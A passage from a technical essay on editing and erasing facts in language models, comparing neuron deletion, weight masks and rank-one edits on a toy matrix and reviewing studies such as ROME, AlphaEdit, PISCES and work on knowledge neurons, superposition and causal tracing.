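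The task is to remove A's Paris score and change nothing else, so A should give (0, 2) and B should still give (1, 3). This is difficult because both facts use neuron 2.

### Deleting neurons

A's Paris score of 3 consists of 2 from neuron 1 and 1 from neuron 2. Removing all of it by deleting neurons means setting both columns to zero:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

A now gives (0, 0) and B gives (0, 2). A loses its city score along with its Paris score because a column contains everything its neuron writes. B loses a point on each score because it shares neuron 2 with A. Deleting only neuron 1 would leave B unchanged, but A would keep a Paris score of 1 and lose half its city score.

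### Deleting single weights

A weight mask can be more selective. It can delete the 2 and the 1 in the top row and leave the bottom row alone:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

A gives (0, 2), exactly as required. B gives (0, 3), so it keeps its city score but loses its Paris score.

No other mask does better. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be 1 if the mask keeps the first and second weights of the top row and 0 if it deletes them. A's Paris score is then $2m_1 + m_2$, which is zero only if both weights are deleted. B's Paris score is $m_2$, because the third weight in that row is already zero. No mask can meet the task, because bringing A's score to zero requires $m_2 = 0$, while keeping B's score at 1 requires $m_2 = 1$. Allowing values between 0 and 1, which would shrink the weights without deleting them, doesn't help, since $2m_1 + m_2$ is still zero only if both are zero.

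A mask can only remove what is already in the matrix, so it can't make up for what B loses from neuron 2. That requires changing some other weight to a new value.

This proof depends on the top row having no negative weights. If we add a fourth neuron that is active for A but not for B and has a Paris weight of −1, A's Paris score becomes 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, and deleting only the first weight leaves 1 − 1 = 0. B keeps its score of 1, so the mask succeeds. A real matrix has thousands of positive and negative weights in each row, so a mask has many chances to succeed by leaving weights that cancel. The weight it deletes needn't be the only one that supported the answer.

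### Writing a rank-one change

The row vector of a rank-one edit determines which keys it affects, and the column vector determines what it adds to their outputs. For B to stay the same, the row vector $r$ must satisfy $r \cdot k_B = 0$.

A's own key doesn't satisfy this, because $k_A \cdot k_B = 1$. The solution is to subtract the part of A's key that points along B's:

$$r = k_A - \frac{k_A \cdot k_B}{k_B \cdot k_B}\,k_B = (1,1,0) - \tfrac{1}{2}(0,1,1) = (1,\ 0.5,\ -0.5)$$

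Now $r \cdot k_B = 0.5 - 0.5 = 0$ and $r \cdot k_A = 1.5$. A's output has to change by (−3, 0), so the column vector is (−3, 0) divided by 1.5, or (−2, 0). The edited matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

A gives (0, 2) and B gives (1, 3), so the edit meets the task exactly. It deletes the same two weights as the mask, but it also writes a new 1 into the third column, and this 1 restores B's Paris score. (The mask's change has rank one too, since it affects only one row. The advantage comes from being able to write.)

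ROME's formula gives a similar but less strict result. It uses $C^{-1}k_A$ as the row vector, where $C$ records how often each pattern of activations occurs in ordinary text. If $C$ is the identity matrix, the formula gives B no special protection, and B's Paris score falls from 1 to −0.5. If $C = I + k_B k_B^T$, which counts B's key once, the score is 0.4. If B's key counts a hundred times as much, the score is 0.99. As the weight on B's key increases further, the result approaches that of the projection above.

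Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, use the strict version. They collect the keys they want to protect in a matrix $K_0$ and compute the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^T$. Those with an eigenvalue of zero point in directions that no protected key uses. With these eigenvectors as the columns of $\hat U$, the projection is

$$P = \hat U \hat U^T, \qquad P K_0 = 0$$

Any change $\Delta$ to the matrix then becomes $\Delta P$, and the protected outputs stay the same because $(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$. In the example, $K_0$ is $k_B$, the eigenvalues are 0, 0 and 2, and $Pk_A$ is again (1, 0.5, −0.5). AlphaEdit also penalises large changes, so here it would stop early, with A's Paris score at 1.2. The penalty has less effect when the projected key is long.

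### What the exact edit costs

A third key, (0, 0, 1), activates only neuron 3. The rank-one edit changes its output from (0, 2) to (1, 2), so a text unrelated to Paris now gets a Paris score. Applying the mask or deleting neurons 1 and 2 leaves the output at (0, 2).

The edit can protect the third key as well. The part of A's key that neither B's key nor the third key uses is (1, 0, 0), and the matrix becomes

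$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Deleting neurons failed, but this edit gets all three outputs right by changing a single weight of a single neuron. It works because neuron 1 is active for A but not for the other two keys. The example is therefore evidence against deleting whole neurons or single weights, but not against editing individual neurons.

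| Operation | Top row afterwards | A | B | Third key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required | – | (0, 2) | (1, 3) | (0, 2) |
| None | (2, 1, 0) | (3, 2) | (1, 3) | (0, 2) |
| Delete neurons 1 and 2 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Mask two weights | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 3) | (0, 2) |
| Rank-one edit protecting B | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 2) | (1, 3) | (1, 2) |
| Rank-one edit protecting B and the third key | (−1, 1, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 3) | (0, 2) |

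The last edit also has a side effect. It lowers the Paris score of a text that activates only neuron 1 from 2 to −1, whereas the first rank-one edit would have lowered it to 0. Protecting this text's key, (1, 0, 0), as well would make any edit impossible. With three neurons there are only three independent keys, and A's key is a combination of the protected ones: (1, 0, 0) + (0, 1, 1) − (0, 0, 1). A's output therefore can't change if the outputs for those keys are fixed.

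A real layer has thousands of neurons, which leaves more room for edits, but it also has far more to protect. Fang and colleagues follow earlier practice and estimate $K_0$ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. They treat every direction with an eigenvalue of at most 0.01 as free, because eigenvalues of exactly zero are rare. Ordinary text still uses these directions a little, so an edit along them can change protected outputs. *BetaEdit* (2026) measured such changes in Llama 3 8B and traced them to this approximation.

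### The same operations in GPT-2 XL

Setting four neurons' columns to zero in one of GPT-2 XL's output matrices, which has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns, changes 4 × 1,600 = 6,400 of the 10.24 million weights, or about 0.06%. The neuron masks that Bayazit and colleagues tested also cover each neuron's incoming weights, which would double the count. Deleting those weights doesn't affect the output if the neuron's outgoing column is already zero.

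A rank-one edit generally changes all 10.24 million weights. But a column vector with 1,600 entries and a row vector with 6,400 entries determine the whole change, about 8,000 numbers in all. ROME's optimiser searches for only the 1,600 entries of the value. FiNE, which rewrites about 20 neurons per fact, would have to find 32,000 numbers in a model of this width.

A mask that deletes 10% of the matrix removes about 1.02 million weights. *One Mask to Rule Them All* used a mask of this size on GPT-2 XL to reverse ROME's edits. Most of the matrix's 1,600 rows lost less than 10% of their weights, but one lost 74.6%.

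Deleting neurons changes the fewest weights, and the rank-one edit changes by far the most. The order is different if we compare the information needed to specify each change. Naming four neurons out of 6,400 takes about 50 bits. The rank-one edit takes about 128,000 bits at 16 bits per number, and a mask that deletes a tenth of the weights in no particular pattern takes about 4.8 million bits. So we can infer little about how simple or precise a change is from the number of parameters it affects alone.

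The small example also makes masking look more precise than it is in a real model. The example has a row for "Paris", so a mask can delete only the weights for "Paris". GPT-2 XL has 1,600 rows for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and the score for "Paris" depends on a weighted sum of all the rows. Deleting a weight in any row therefore affects the scores of many words. In a rank-one edit, the column vector can point in whatever direction the later layers require.

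### Undoing the change

Anyone who keeps a copy of the original matrix, or a smaller record of the change, can undo all three operations. For deleted neurons or weights, the record must contain the old values and their positions. For a rank-one edit, it needs only the two vectors. Subtracting their product undoes the edit, even after later edits, because each edit is a separate addition.

Without a record, deletion is harder to undo. A zero in the matrix shows that a weight may be missing but not whether it was 2 or 5. A rank-one edit leaves the old weights and the change mixed together, and it is sometimes possible to separate them. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, used singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by size:

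$$\hat W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^T$$

If the edit is large compared with the rest of the matrix, it should make up most of the first few pieces. In GPT-2 XL, the first piece was almost parallel to ROME's change, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Removing the first 11 pieces restored the model's original next token for 94.5% of 310 edits. In Qwen2.5 7B, where no single piece matched the edit so closely, the best restoration rate was 62.9%. The method would fail on the three-neuron matrix because the edit there is smaller than the original weights and doesn't dominate the first piece.

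The table below compares the operations in the forms researchers have mainly used: Dai and colleagues' erasure, ROME, and the masks that Bayazit and colleagues trained. The weight counts are for one output matrix in GPT-2 XL.

| | Deleting neurons | Rank-one edit | Weight mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | A few whole columns; 6,400 weights for four neurons | Usually every weight, by amounts that about 8,000 numbers determine | Scattered single weights; 1.02 million for a 10% mask |
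| Can it write new content? | No, although rewriting the same columns can | Yes | No; it can only change the balance among the remaining weights |
| Data needed | Several wordings of each fact, with the right answer | The fact with its new answer, and ordinary text to estimate $C$ | The target facts, thousands of control facts, and ordinary text |
| How the method chooses its target | An attribution score ranks the neurons | Causal tracing suggests the layer; the subject's key and $C$ set the row vector | An optimiser searches all the weights that the mask may delete |
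| How to undo it | Put back the stored columns | Subtract the stored product; without a record, dropping the largest pieces often works | Put back the stored weights at their old positions |

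## Is the neuron the right unit?

Deleting whole neurons did the most damage in the three-neuron matrix because the two facts shared neuron 2. If facts in a real model mostly did not share neurons, this problem would disappear and the neuron would be the natural unit to edit. When a neuron method fails, it is hard to tell whether facts do not line up with neurons or the method picked or changed the neurons badly.

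### What the GPT-2 XL score measures

In Meng and colleagues' test on GPT-2 XL, the knowledge neurons method barely improved on the unedited model (28.7 against 22.2 for efficacy, 28.0 against 24.7 for generalization). This is probably due in part to moving the method from BERT to a GPT-style model. Niu and colleagues quote results for two more models from *Editing Large Language Models*. On CounterFact, the method inserted the new answer in 47.86% of cases in T5-XL but only 1.66% in GPT-J. On zsRE, the figures were 22.51% and 11.34%. T5, like BERT, was trained to fill in blanks, while GPT-J, like GPT-2, was trained to continue text. Two models are too few to establish the cause, but the results are consistent with the method working better in blank-filling models.

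Still, the best of these figures is below one half, so the method edits poorly even where it works best. The likely reason is that it sets the new weights by a fixed formula. FiNE also changes only a few columns, but it optimises the new values and inserts nearly every new answer. The score on GPT-2 XL is therefore much better evidence about how the method sets weights than about which weights it changes.

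### Neuron masks against weight masks

Bayazit and colleagues compared weights and neurons more directly. Besides their weight masks, they trained masks that had to keep or delete each neuron as a whole. On the WordNet facts, the neuron masks suppressed the target facts more strongly than the weight masks did, but they raised perplexity on the control facts by 22.2, while the weight masks lowered it by 0.2.

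Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more things than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each thing and reusing those neurons in other combinations. If a layer has four neurons and each concept uses two, there are six possible pairs, so the layer can hold six concepts. Deleting both neurons of one concept also damages four of the other five, and only the concept that uses the remaining two neurons is unaffected. Deleting just one neuron weakens three concepts and removes none. A mask over single weights can do better, because it can delete the part of a neuron's column that matters for the target and keep the rest.

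The numbers fit this hypothesis, but they would probably look similar without superposition. A neuron mask is a weight mask that deletes weights in complete blocks, so the best weight mask can never have a higher loss than the best neuron mask, whatever the neurons represent. The two kinds of mask also suppressed the facts to different degrees, and stronger suppression tends to do more damage to the model, as it did when Bayazit and colleagues combined three weight masks. A fairer test would compare the two kinds of mask at equal suppression.

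### Neurons for grammar

Niu and colleagues ran Dai and colleagues' search in BERT on grammar instead of facts. They took 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses", and looked for the neurons behind the choice between "this", "that", "these" and "those".

The knowledge-neuron method identified one neuron, in the eleventh of BERT's 12 layers, for 93% of the word pairs with "this" and 75% of those with "that". It identified another, in the tenth layer, for every pair with "these" or "those". It identified neither neuron for words of the opposite number. When Niu and colleagues set the plural neuron to zero, other plural words such as "both" and "several" also became less likely, and most singular words became more likely. By the method's measures, grammatical number is about as localized as facts are, and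 it is found in the same top layers.

The plural neuron's effect doesn't exactly match grammatical number, though. Suppressing the neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can go with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more often appears with a plural one. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that such neurons track which words tend to occur together.

The edits also rarely changed BERT's choice. They made "this" about four times as probable and "these" less than half as probable, but BERT still picked the grammatical word in 94.8% of pairs, down from 100%. On three similar sets of sentences, accuracy fell by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points.

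Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. The grammar neurons are weak evidence for this, since a network that predicts text needs both grammar and facts, and finding neurons for one isn't evidence against neurons for the other. The small number of changed answers is stronger evidence. A neuron can rank highest in attribution and change probabilities severalfold while the rest of the network still determines the answer.

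Their symmetry and synonym tests concern ROME, so they don't compare neurons with other units. They do show that a larger unit doesn't solve every problem:

| Model | Test | New answer on the editing prompt (%) | New answer on the test prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Symmetry: capital of a country, two relations | 96.4 and 99.8 | 23.7 and 25.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | Synonym: field of work, then occupation | 99.8 | 52.4 |
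| LLaMA-2 7B | Symmetry: capital of a country, two relations | 100 and 100 | 33.4 and 33.6 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Synonym: field of work, then occupation | 100 | 58.4 |

In the synonym test, if an edit changes the philosopher Anaxagoras's field to linguistics, the model should also call him a linguist. Changing the whole matrix was far more reliable than changing a few neurons, but about half of the whole-matrix edits still didn't carry over to the job title.

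### Do rewordings use the same neurons?

If a fact has its own neurons, asking about it in different words should lead to the same ones. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, looked at each wording separately, in GPT-2, LLaMA-2 7B and LLaMA-3 8B. If $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the set of knowledge neurons for wording $i$, their consistency score is the share of all these neurons that appear for more than one wording:

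$$CS = \frac{\left|\{n : n \text{ is in more than one } \mathcal{N}_i\}\right|}{\left|\bigcup_i \mathcal{N}_i\right|}$$

A fact counted as inconsistent if its score fell below a fixed threshold. To avoid depending on one attribution method, the study used three. All three classed the same 42% of facts as inconsistent in GPT-2, 55% in LLaMA-2 and 77% in LLaMA-3.

These percentages depend on the threshold, so the scores themselves are more informative. In LLaMA-3, inconsistent facts averaged 0.03. Even the "consistent" facts averaged only 0.16 to 0.19, so more than four fifths of their neurons appeared for only one wording. On this measure, hardly any fact has a fixed set of neurons.

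But a fact can still have a small fixed core of neurons when the score is low. Suppose four neurons express a fact in all nine wordings, and each wording adds four neurons of its own that respond to its phrasing. The total is 4 + 9 × 4 = 40 neurons, of which only four appear more than once, so the score is 0.10. Dai and colleagues compared rewordings to filter out such extra neurons.

An erasure experiment gives better evidence, because deleting the neurons selected for one wording would also delete any fixed core. Chen and colleagues set the outgoing weights of the selected neurons to zero. The table shows their results for LLaMA-3 8B. In the first three numeric columns, a score of 1 is perfect.

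| Facts | Neurons deleted | Erased in the original wording | Erased in other wordings | Unrelated answers intact | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Those of the original wording | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Inconsistent | Those of the original wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Inconsistent | Those of all wordings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Inconsistent | Those chosen for consistency | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

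For inconsistent facts, deleting the neurons for one wording had almost no effect on the other wordings. Deleting the neurons for all wordings worked better, but it roughly doubled the model's perplexity and ruined half of the unrelated answers. GPT-2 showed the same pattern. Its scores in other wordings were 0.09 for the smaller deletion and 0.60 for the larger one, which raised perplexity by 202%.

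In LLaMA-3, deleting the neurons that the method had picked out as expressing an answer removed that answer only about a third of the time, even when the question kept its original wording.

Chen and colleagues propose an alternative, query localization, in which knowledge neurons belong to a question rather than a fact, and attention selects which of them become active. To test the role of attention, they found the positions that received the most attention and lowered or raised the attention scores there. The activations of the question's own neurons changed considerably, while those of neurons for other wordings and of random neurons hardly changed. This result is consistent with selection, but it would also occur if attention only supplied the neurons' input, because a neuron that is already nearly inactive on a question has little activation to lose when its input weakens.

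The last row of the table complicates their account. For this row, they scored each neuron by its average score across wordings and subtracted a penalty for how much it varied:

$$CAS = \beta_1 \mu - \beta_2 \sigma$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are adjustable weights. Deleting neurons chosen this way erased inconsistent facts in other wordings far more often than deleting neurons chosen from a single wording (0.30 against 0.04), with little damage elsewhere. Chen and colleagues present this as support for query localization. But their method looks for neurons that matter however the question is phrased, much as Dai and colleagues' method did. So even "inconsistent" facts seem to share some neurons across wordings, although deleting those neurons leaves most of the answers in place.

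### The case for features

If superposition is real, the obvious remedy is to undo it. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and to reconstruct the original activations from that list:

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,h + b), \qquad h \approx W_{dec}\,f$$

Each entry of $f$ is one feature, and the matching column of $W_{dec}$ is its direction. The function $\sigma$ sets weak entries to zero. In the layer with four neurons and six concepts, a good autoencoder would have six features, one for each pair.

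Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, compared features with neurons in Gemma-2 models of 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each fact, they set the strongest features to zero, rebuilt the activations from the remaining features, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. Removing features from the residual stream after the feed-forward layer cut this probability by about 85%, roughly 1.9 times as much as removing knowledge neurons did. Removing one such feature cut it by about 60%, three times the effect of removing one neuron. They also asked GPT-4o-mini to predict when each unit would be active. Its predictions correlated with the real activations at about 0.6 for these features, four times the correlation for neurons.

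The comparison of effects favors residual-stream features. The residual stream contains what all earlier layers have added, so one feature there can carry the output of many neurons, and removing it should do more than removing one neuron. Features of the feed-forward activations are a fairer comparison, and their effects came within about 10% of those of the residual-stream features, but each of them also combines many neurons.

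Erasure bears more directly on whether the neuron is the right unit. Chen and colleagues invented 1,500 private facts, such as a person's social security number, worded each in six ways, and fine-tuned the models to learn them. They then erased the facts with two methods. The neuron method set whole columns of the output matrix to zero. The feature method, FeatureEdit (called FeatureErase in another version of the paper), traced each relevant feature back to the activations, selected the positions where the feature was strong, and set the matching weights to zero.

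| | Feature method | Neuron method |
|---|---|---|
| Erased in the original wording | about 0.8 | about 0.65 |
| Erased in other wordings | about 0.7 | about 0.25 |
| Unrelated answers intact | about 0.7 | about 0.2 |
| Change in perplexity | about 0.1 | about 0.3 |

These differences are large, but the neuron method used as the baseline may be unusually destructive in this experiment. It ruined about 80% of unrelated answers, while neuron erasure never ruined more than half in *Knowledge Localization*, a paper with the same first two authors. The models had also just learned these facts through fine-tuning, which may store them differently from the original training.

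It isn't clear that the feature method is finer than a neuron method. Chen and colleagues write that it deletes single weights, but the traced vector has one entry per neuron, so a threshold on it selects neurons. Their formula also uses the feature's number as the row of the weight to delete, but there are far more features than rows, so many features have no corresponding row. If the method clears the whole column of each neuron it selects, the experiment compares two ways of choosing neurons, one of which uses features. Chen and colleagues describe the step from features to weights as suboptimal.

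### PISCES: removing one direction from many neurons

PISCES (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025, *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*) applies the autoencoder to the weights themselves, which makes it clearer what the method changes. A feed-forward layer's output is a sum of its neurons' columns, so an autoencoder trained on these outputs can also split a single column $w_i$ into features. Let $m_f^i$ be the strength of feature $f$ in that column, $d_f$ the feature's direction, and $\hat m_f$ its greatest strength in any of the layer's columns.

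To erase a concept such as Harry Potter, the method first multiplies every feature direction by the unembedding matrix to see which words it promotes or suppresses. It keeps features whose top or bottom words mostly belong to the concept, and a person checks the list. It then selects the columns that contain such a feature strongly enough:

$$m_f^i \ge \tau\, \hat m_f$$

In these columns, it replaces $m_f^i$ with $-\mu \hat m_f$ and rebuilds the column. The threshold $\tau$ controls how many neurons change and $\mu$ how strongly. Apart from small reconstruction errors, the column changes by

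$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - (m_f^i + \mu \hat m_f)\, d_f$$

The rest of the column is unchanged. Across the whole matrix, the edit is a rank-one change for each feature, with $d_f$ as the column vector and a row vector that is zero for all unselected neurons. Unlike ROME's edits, it changes only the selected neurons, and it preserves most of their output, which deletion would remove. When $\mu$ is positive, the edit goes beyond deletion because the edited neurons push the model away from the concept.

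Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased 11 concepts from instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared PISCES with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two unlearning methods that rely on fine-tuning: RMU, which alters internal representations, and ELM, which trains a low-rank update. For each concept, they chose each method's settings from 100 candidates. The last column below shows the results after they fine-tuned the edited model on text about the erased concept, with the answers to the test questions removed. All figures are percentages of the original model's score.

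| Model | Method | Questions about the concept | Similar topics | General knowledge | Questions about the concept after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| | AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 | 79.5 |
| | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
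| | AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 102.3 |
| | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

PISCES's most impressive result is its resistance to relearning. In Llama, the other methods' erasures practically vanished after fine-tuning, while PISCES kept about a third of the original accuracy from coming back. In Gemma, MEMIT did equally well on this test, but the model lost more than 40% of its general knowledge. On erasure itself, PISCES beat the next-best method by only 0.7 points in Gemma and 0.6 in Llama, well within the margins of error of about three to four points.

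The method depends on the autoencoder having found the right features. It worked best for concepts such as golf and baseball, which had clear features of their own, and worse for uranium, which didn't. Selecting more features also tended to leave the model with less general knowledge after the erasure (a correlation of −0.64 across the 11 concepts), probably because each rebuilt column adds a small error.

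PISCES can't show directly that removing features works better than deleting neurons, because none of its four baselines deletes neurons. It also removes broad concepts rather than single facts, and a concept such as baseball is much more likely to have its own feature than the fact that one particular player plays it. PISCES does show that a method can erase a concept while leaving most of every neuron in place, and that the erasure can last longer than with methods that don't decompose neurons.

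### The neuron view's reply

In 2026, several groups challenged the premise behind features, that neurons are too tangled to study. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that explaining a model's behaviour takes no more neurons than autoencoder features, and built a method for tracing the model's computations through neurons alone.

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made the boldest version of the argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a neuron with two jobs can count as two clean poles. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are still unexplained. The figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata stresses that they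 depend on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job.

On this account, researchers misread the evidence for superposition. The best-known examples came from InceptionV1, an old image classifier whose last-layer neurons often seemed to respond to arbitrary mixtures of things. After changes to the architecture, but with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. A neuron that seems to combine unrelated meanings has often spread from one meaning to a related one. For example, a neuron that at first detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Deleting such a neuron would still affect several things, but Cammarata would expect them to be related.

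In a mixture-of-experts model, Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts selected on each pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could judge with 95% accuracy whether that neuron would fire in a passage, although the comparison with random text made this easier. The researchers also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

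In a reply published soon after, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous writer inneratom-ai (2026) allowed 23 open models the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted the neurons they needed on each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. A large model may have neurons with clearer functions and still need many more of them for each token.

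### Readable neurons, shared facts

The strongest evidence that individual neurons can be interpreted also suggests that facts are usually not confined to a few of them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the output, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. But making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. Those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so the researchers call facts distributed but still readable.

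One of their examples, from Llama 3.1 8B, shows how both can be true. A neuron in layer 28 adds "John" both when the prompt is about the author of the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Its output is easy to describe and isn't polysemantic. But deleting the neuron to erase the Gospel's author would also weaken the model's recall of the program's name. The neuron for India that FiNE found in GPT-J presents the same difficulty.

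The 1% figure is therefore less reassuring for someone editing a model than for someone trying to understand it. It counts only cases where a neuron contributes two unrelated things at the same time, but a deletion affects everything the neuron does, including uses that never coincide.

Deleting neurons should have side effects whether neurons are readable or store facts in superposition. With superposition, the damage should fall on unrelated facts, whereas with readable neurons it should fall mainly on facts that share a name, a place or a type of answer with the target. Bayazit and colleagues removed every control fact that shared a subject or object with the targets, and their neuron masks still harmed the rest. That favours superposition somewhat, although the control facts came from the same database as the targets and mostly had the same form, such as "A chart is a map". GPT-2 small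 is also much smaller and older than the models in the 2026 work. A better test would be to delete neurons in a current model and sort the damaged facts by how closely they relate to the target.

### Must an erasure delete whole neurons?

ROME had already shown that replacing an answer doesn't require choosing particular neurons. The evidence that erasure requires working neuron by neuron is no better, since none of these studies found a fact that disappears only when whole neurons are deleted. Weight masks suppress facts while leaving part of every neuron in place, and PISCES removes concepts while keeping most of each column it edits. Both methods may leave some of the knowledge behind, but deleting neurons did worse, with two thirds of LLaMA-3's answers surviving even in the original wording.

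Neurons may still be the right unit for some purposes. No experiment here compared them with a finer unit using equally good methods and at equal suppression. NeuMuter did little harm by turning neurons down instead of deleting them, so some of the damage in these comparisons may come from crude deletion rather than from the choice of unit. Whole neurons were also a good unit for removing biology from the models that Shilov and colleagues built, because the developers had trained the models to confine the topic to particular neurons from the start.

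## Does a successful edit show where the fact was stored?

When changing part of a network changes a fact, researchers often conclude that the fact was stored in that part. Dai and colleagues used this reasoning to support knowledge neurons, and Meng and colleagues used it to support storage in the middle feed-forward layers. If the inference were sound, every successful neuron edit would be evidence that facts are stored in neurons.

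But a successful edit shows only that the changed weights can now produce "Paris" for "Space Needle" in the edited model. Where the fact was stored depends on which weights produced "Seattle" in the original model.

### The case for the inference

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues ran ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL and compared the results with causal tracing. Edits worked best at the last subject token, where both generalization and specificity peaked in the middle layers. Generalization was highest at layer 18, next to layer 17, where the feed-forward effect was centred in the tracing experiment. Edits at earlier or later tokens generalized poorly, were unspecific, or both. When they edited attention modules in late layers instead, the model merely repeated the new answer. They concluded that they accurately understood both where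 and how the model stores facts.

This agreement is better evidence than one edit at one layer. However, we would expect a peak in the middle layers even if the old fact was stored elsewhere and those layers were only a convenient place to write the new one. ROME needs a key that identifies the subject, and the lowest layers may not have combined the tokens of the subject's name yet. It also needs attention in later layers to carry the new value to the end of the prompt, and few such layers are left near the top of the network.

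The comparison also used averages over many facts. Suppose tracing points to layer 5 for one fact and layer 18 for another. If a fact's location matters for editing, the first should be easier to edit at layer 5 and the second at layer 18, but an average over both facts can't show whether they are.

### Tracing and editing, one fact at a time

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) made the comparison separately for each fact. They took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, so that there was some knowledge to locate. For many of these facts, tracing pointed to layers that ROME and MEMIT don't usually edit, such as layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

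They edited each fact with ROME at nine of GPT-J's 28 layers and measured success by the rewrite score, the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{edited}}[o^*] - P[o^*]}{1 - P[o^*]}$$

For tracing, they divided the indirect effect by the total effect. This ratio, IE/TE, is 1 when restoring the clean outputs fully recovers the probability of the right answer. They restored five feed-forward layers at a time.

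ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6, its default, and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. At layer 6, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

They then used a regression to predict the rewrite score. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%, so knowing where tracing had located a fact barely helped predict whether the edit would work.

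Nearly every edit succeeded at every layer but the last, so most of the variance must come from the difference between the last layer and the others. The 94.7% therefore mainly reflects that the last layer is a bad place to edit. The high success rate at the other layers also leaves little variation for tracing to explain, which may make tracing look worse than it is.

Success on rewordings is a better test because it varied more, and the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of that variation. This left most of the variation for tracing to explain, but adding the tracing results raised the figure only to 30.3%. The researchers found the same pattern with GPT-2 XL, with the zsRE questions, and when they located facts by setting outputs to zero instead of restoring them.

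Hase and colleagues looked separately at the 74 facts whose tracing effect was concentrated in a few layers, since most facts might be spread over so many layers that any edit hits part of them. Even for these 74, tracing explained only another 0.2% of the variance.

### Would tracing help more with erasing a fact?

Replacing an answer may simply be the wrong test. To insert "Paris", an editor needs a place to write, whereas to remove "Seattle" it should help to know where "Seattle" is. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other tasks:

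- Tracing Reversal makes the model give the answer that it gave when noise obscured the subject.
- Fact Erasure lowers the probability of the right answer.
- Fact Amplification raises that probability further.
- Fact Forcing makes the model give the right answer even though noise obscures the subject.

Fact Forcing has no practical use, but it resembles causal tracing most closely, since the goal of both is to recover the right answer from a corrupted prompt. The table shows the share of variance in the rewrite score that the regression explained, first with the layer alone and then with tracing added.

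| Task | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning one layer | Fine-tuning five layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the answer | 94.7 → 94.8% | 67.7 → 67.8% | 75.6 → 75.8% | 77.5 → 77.7% |
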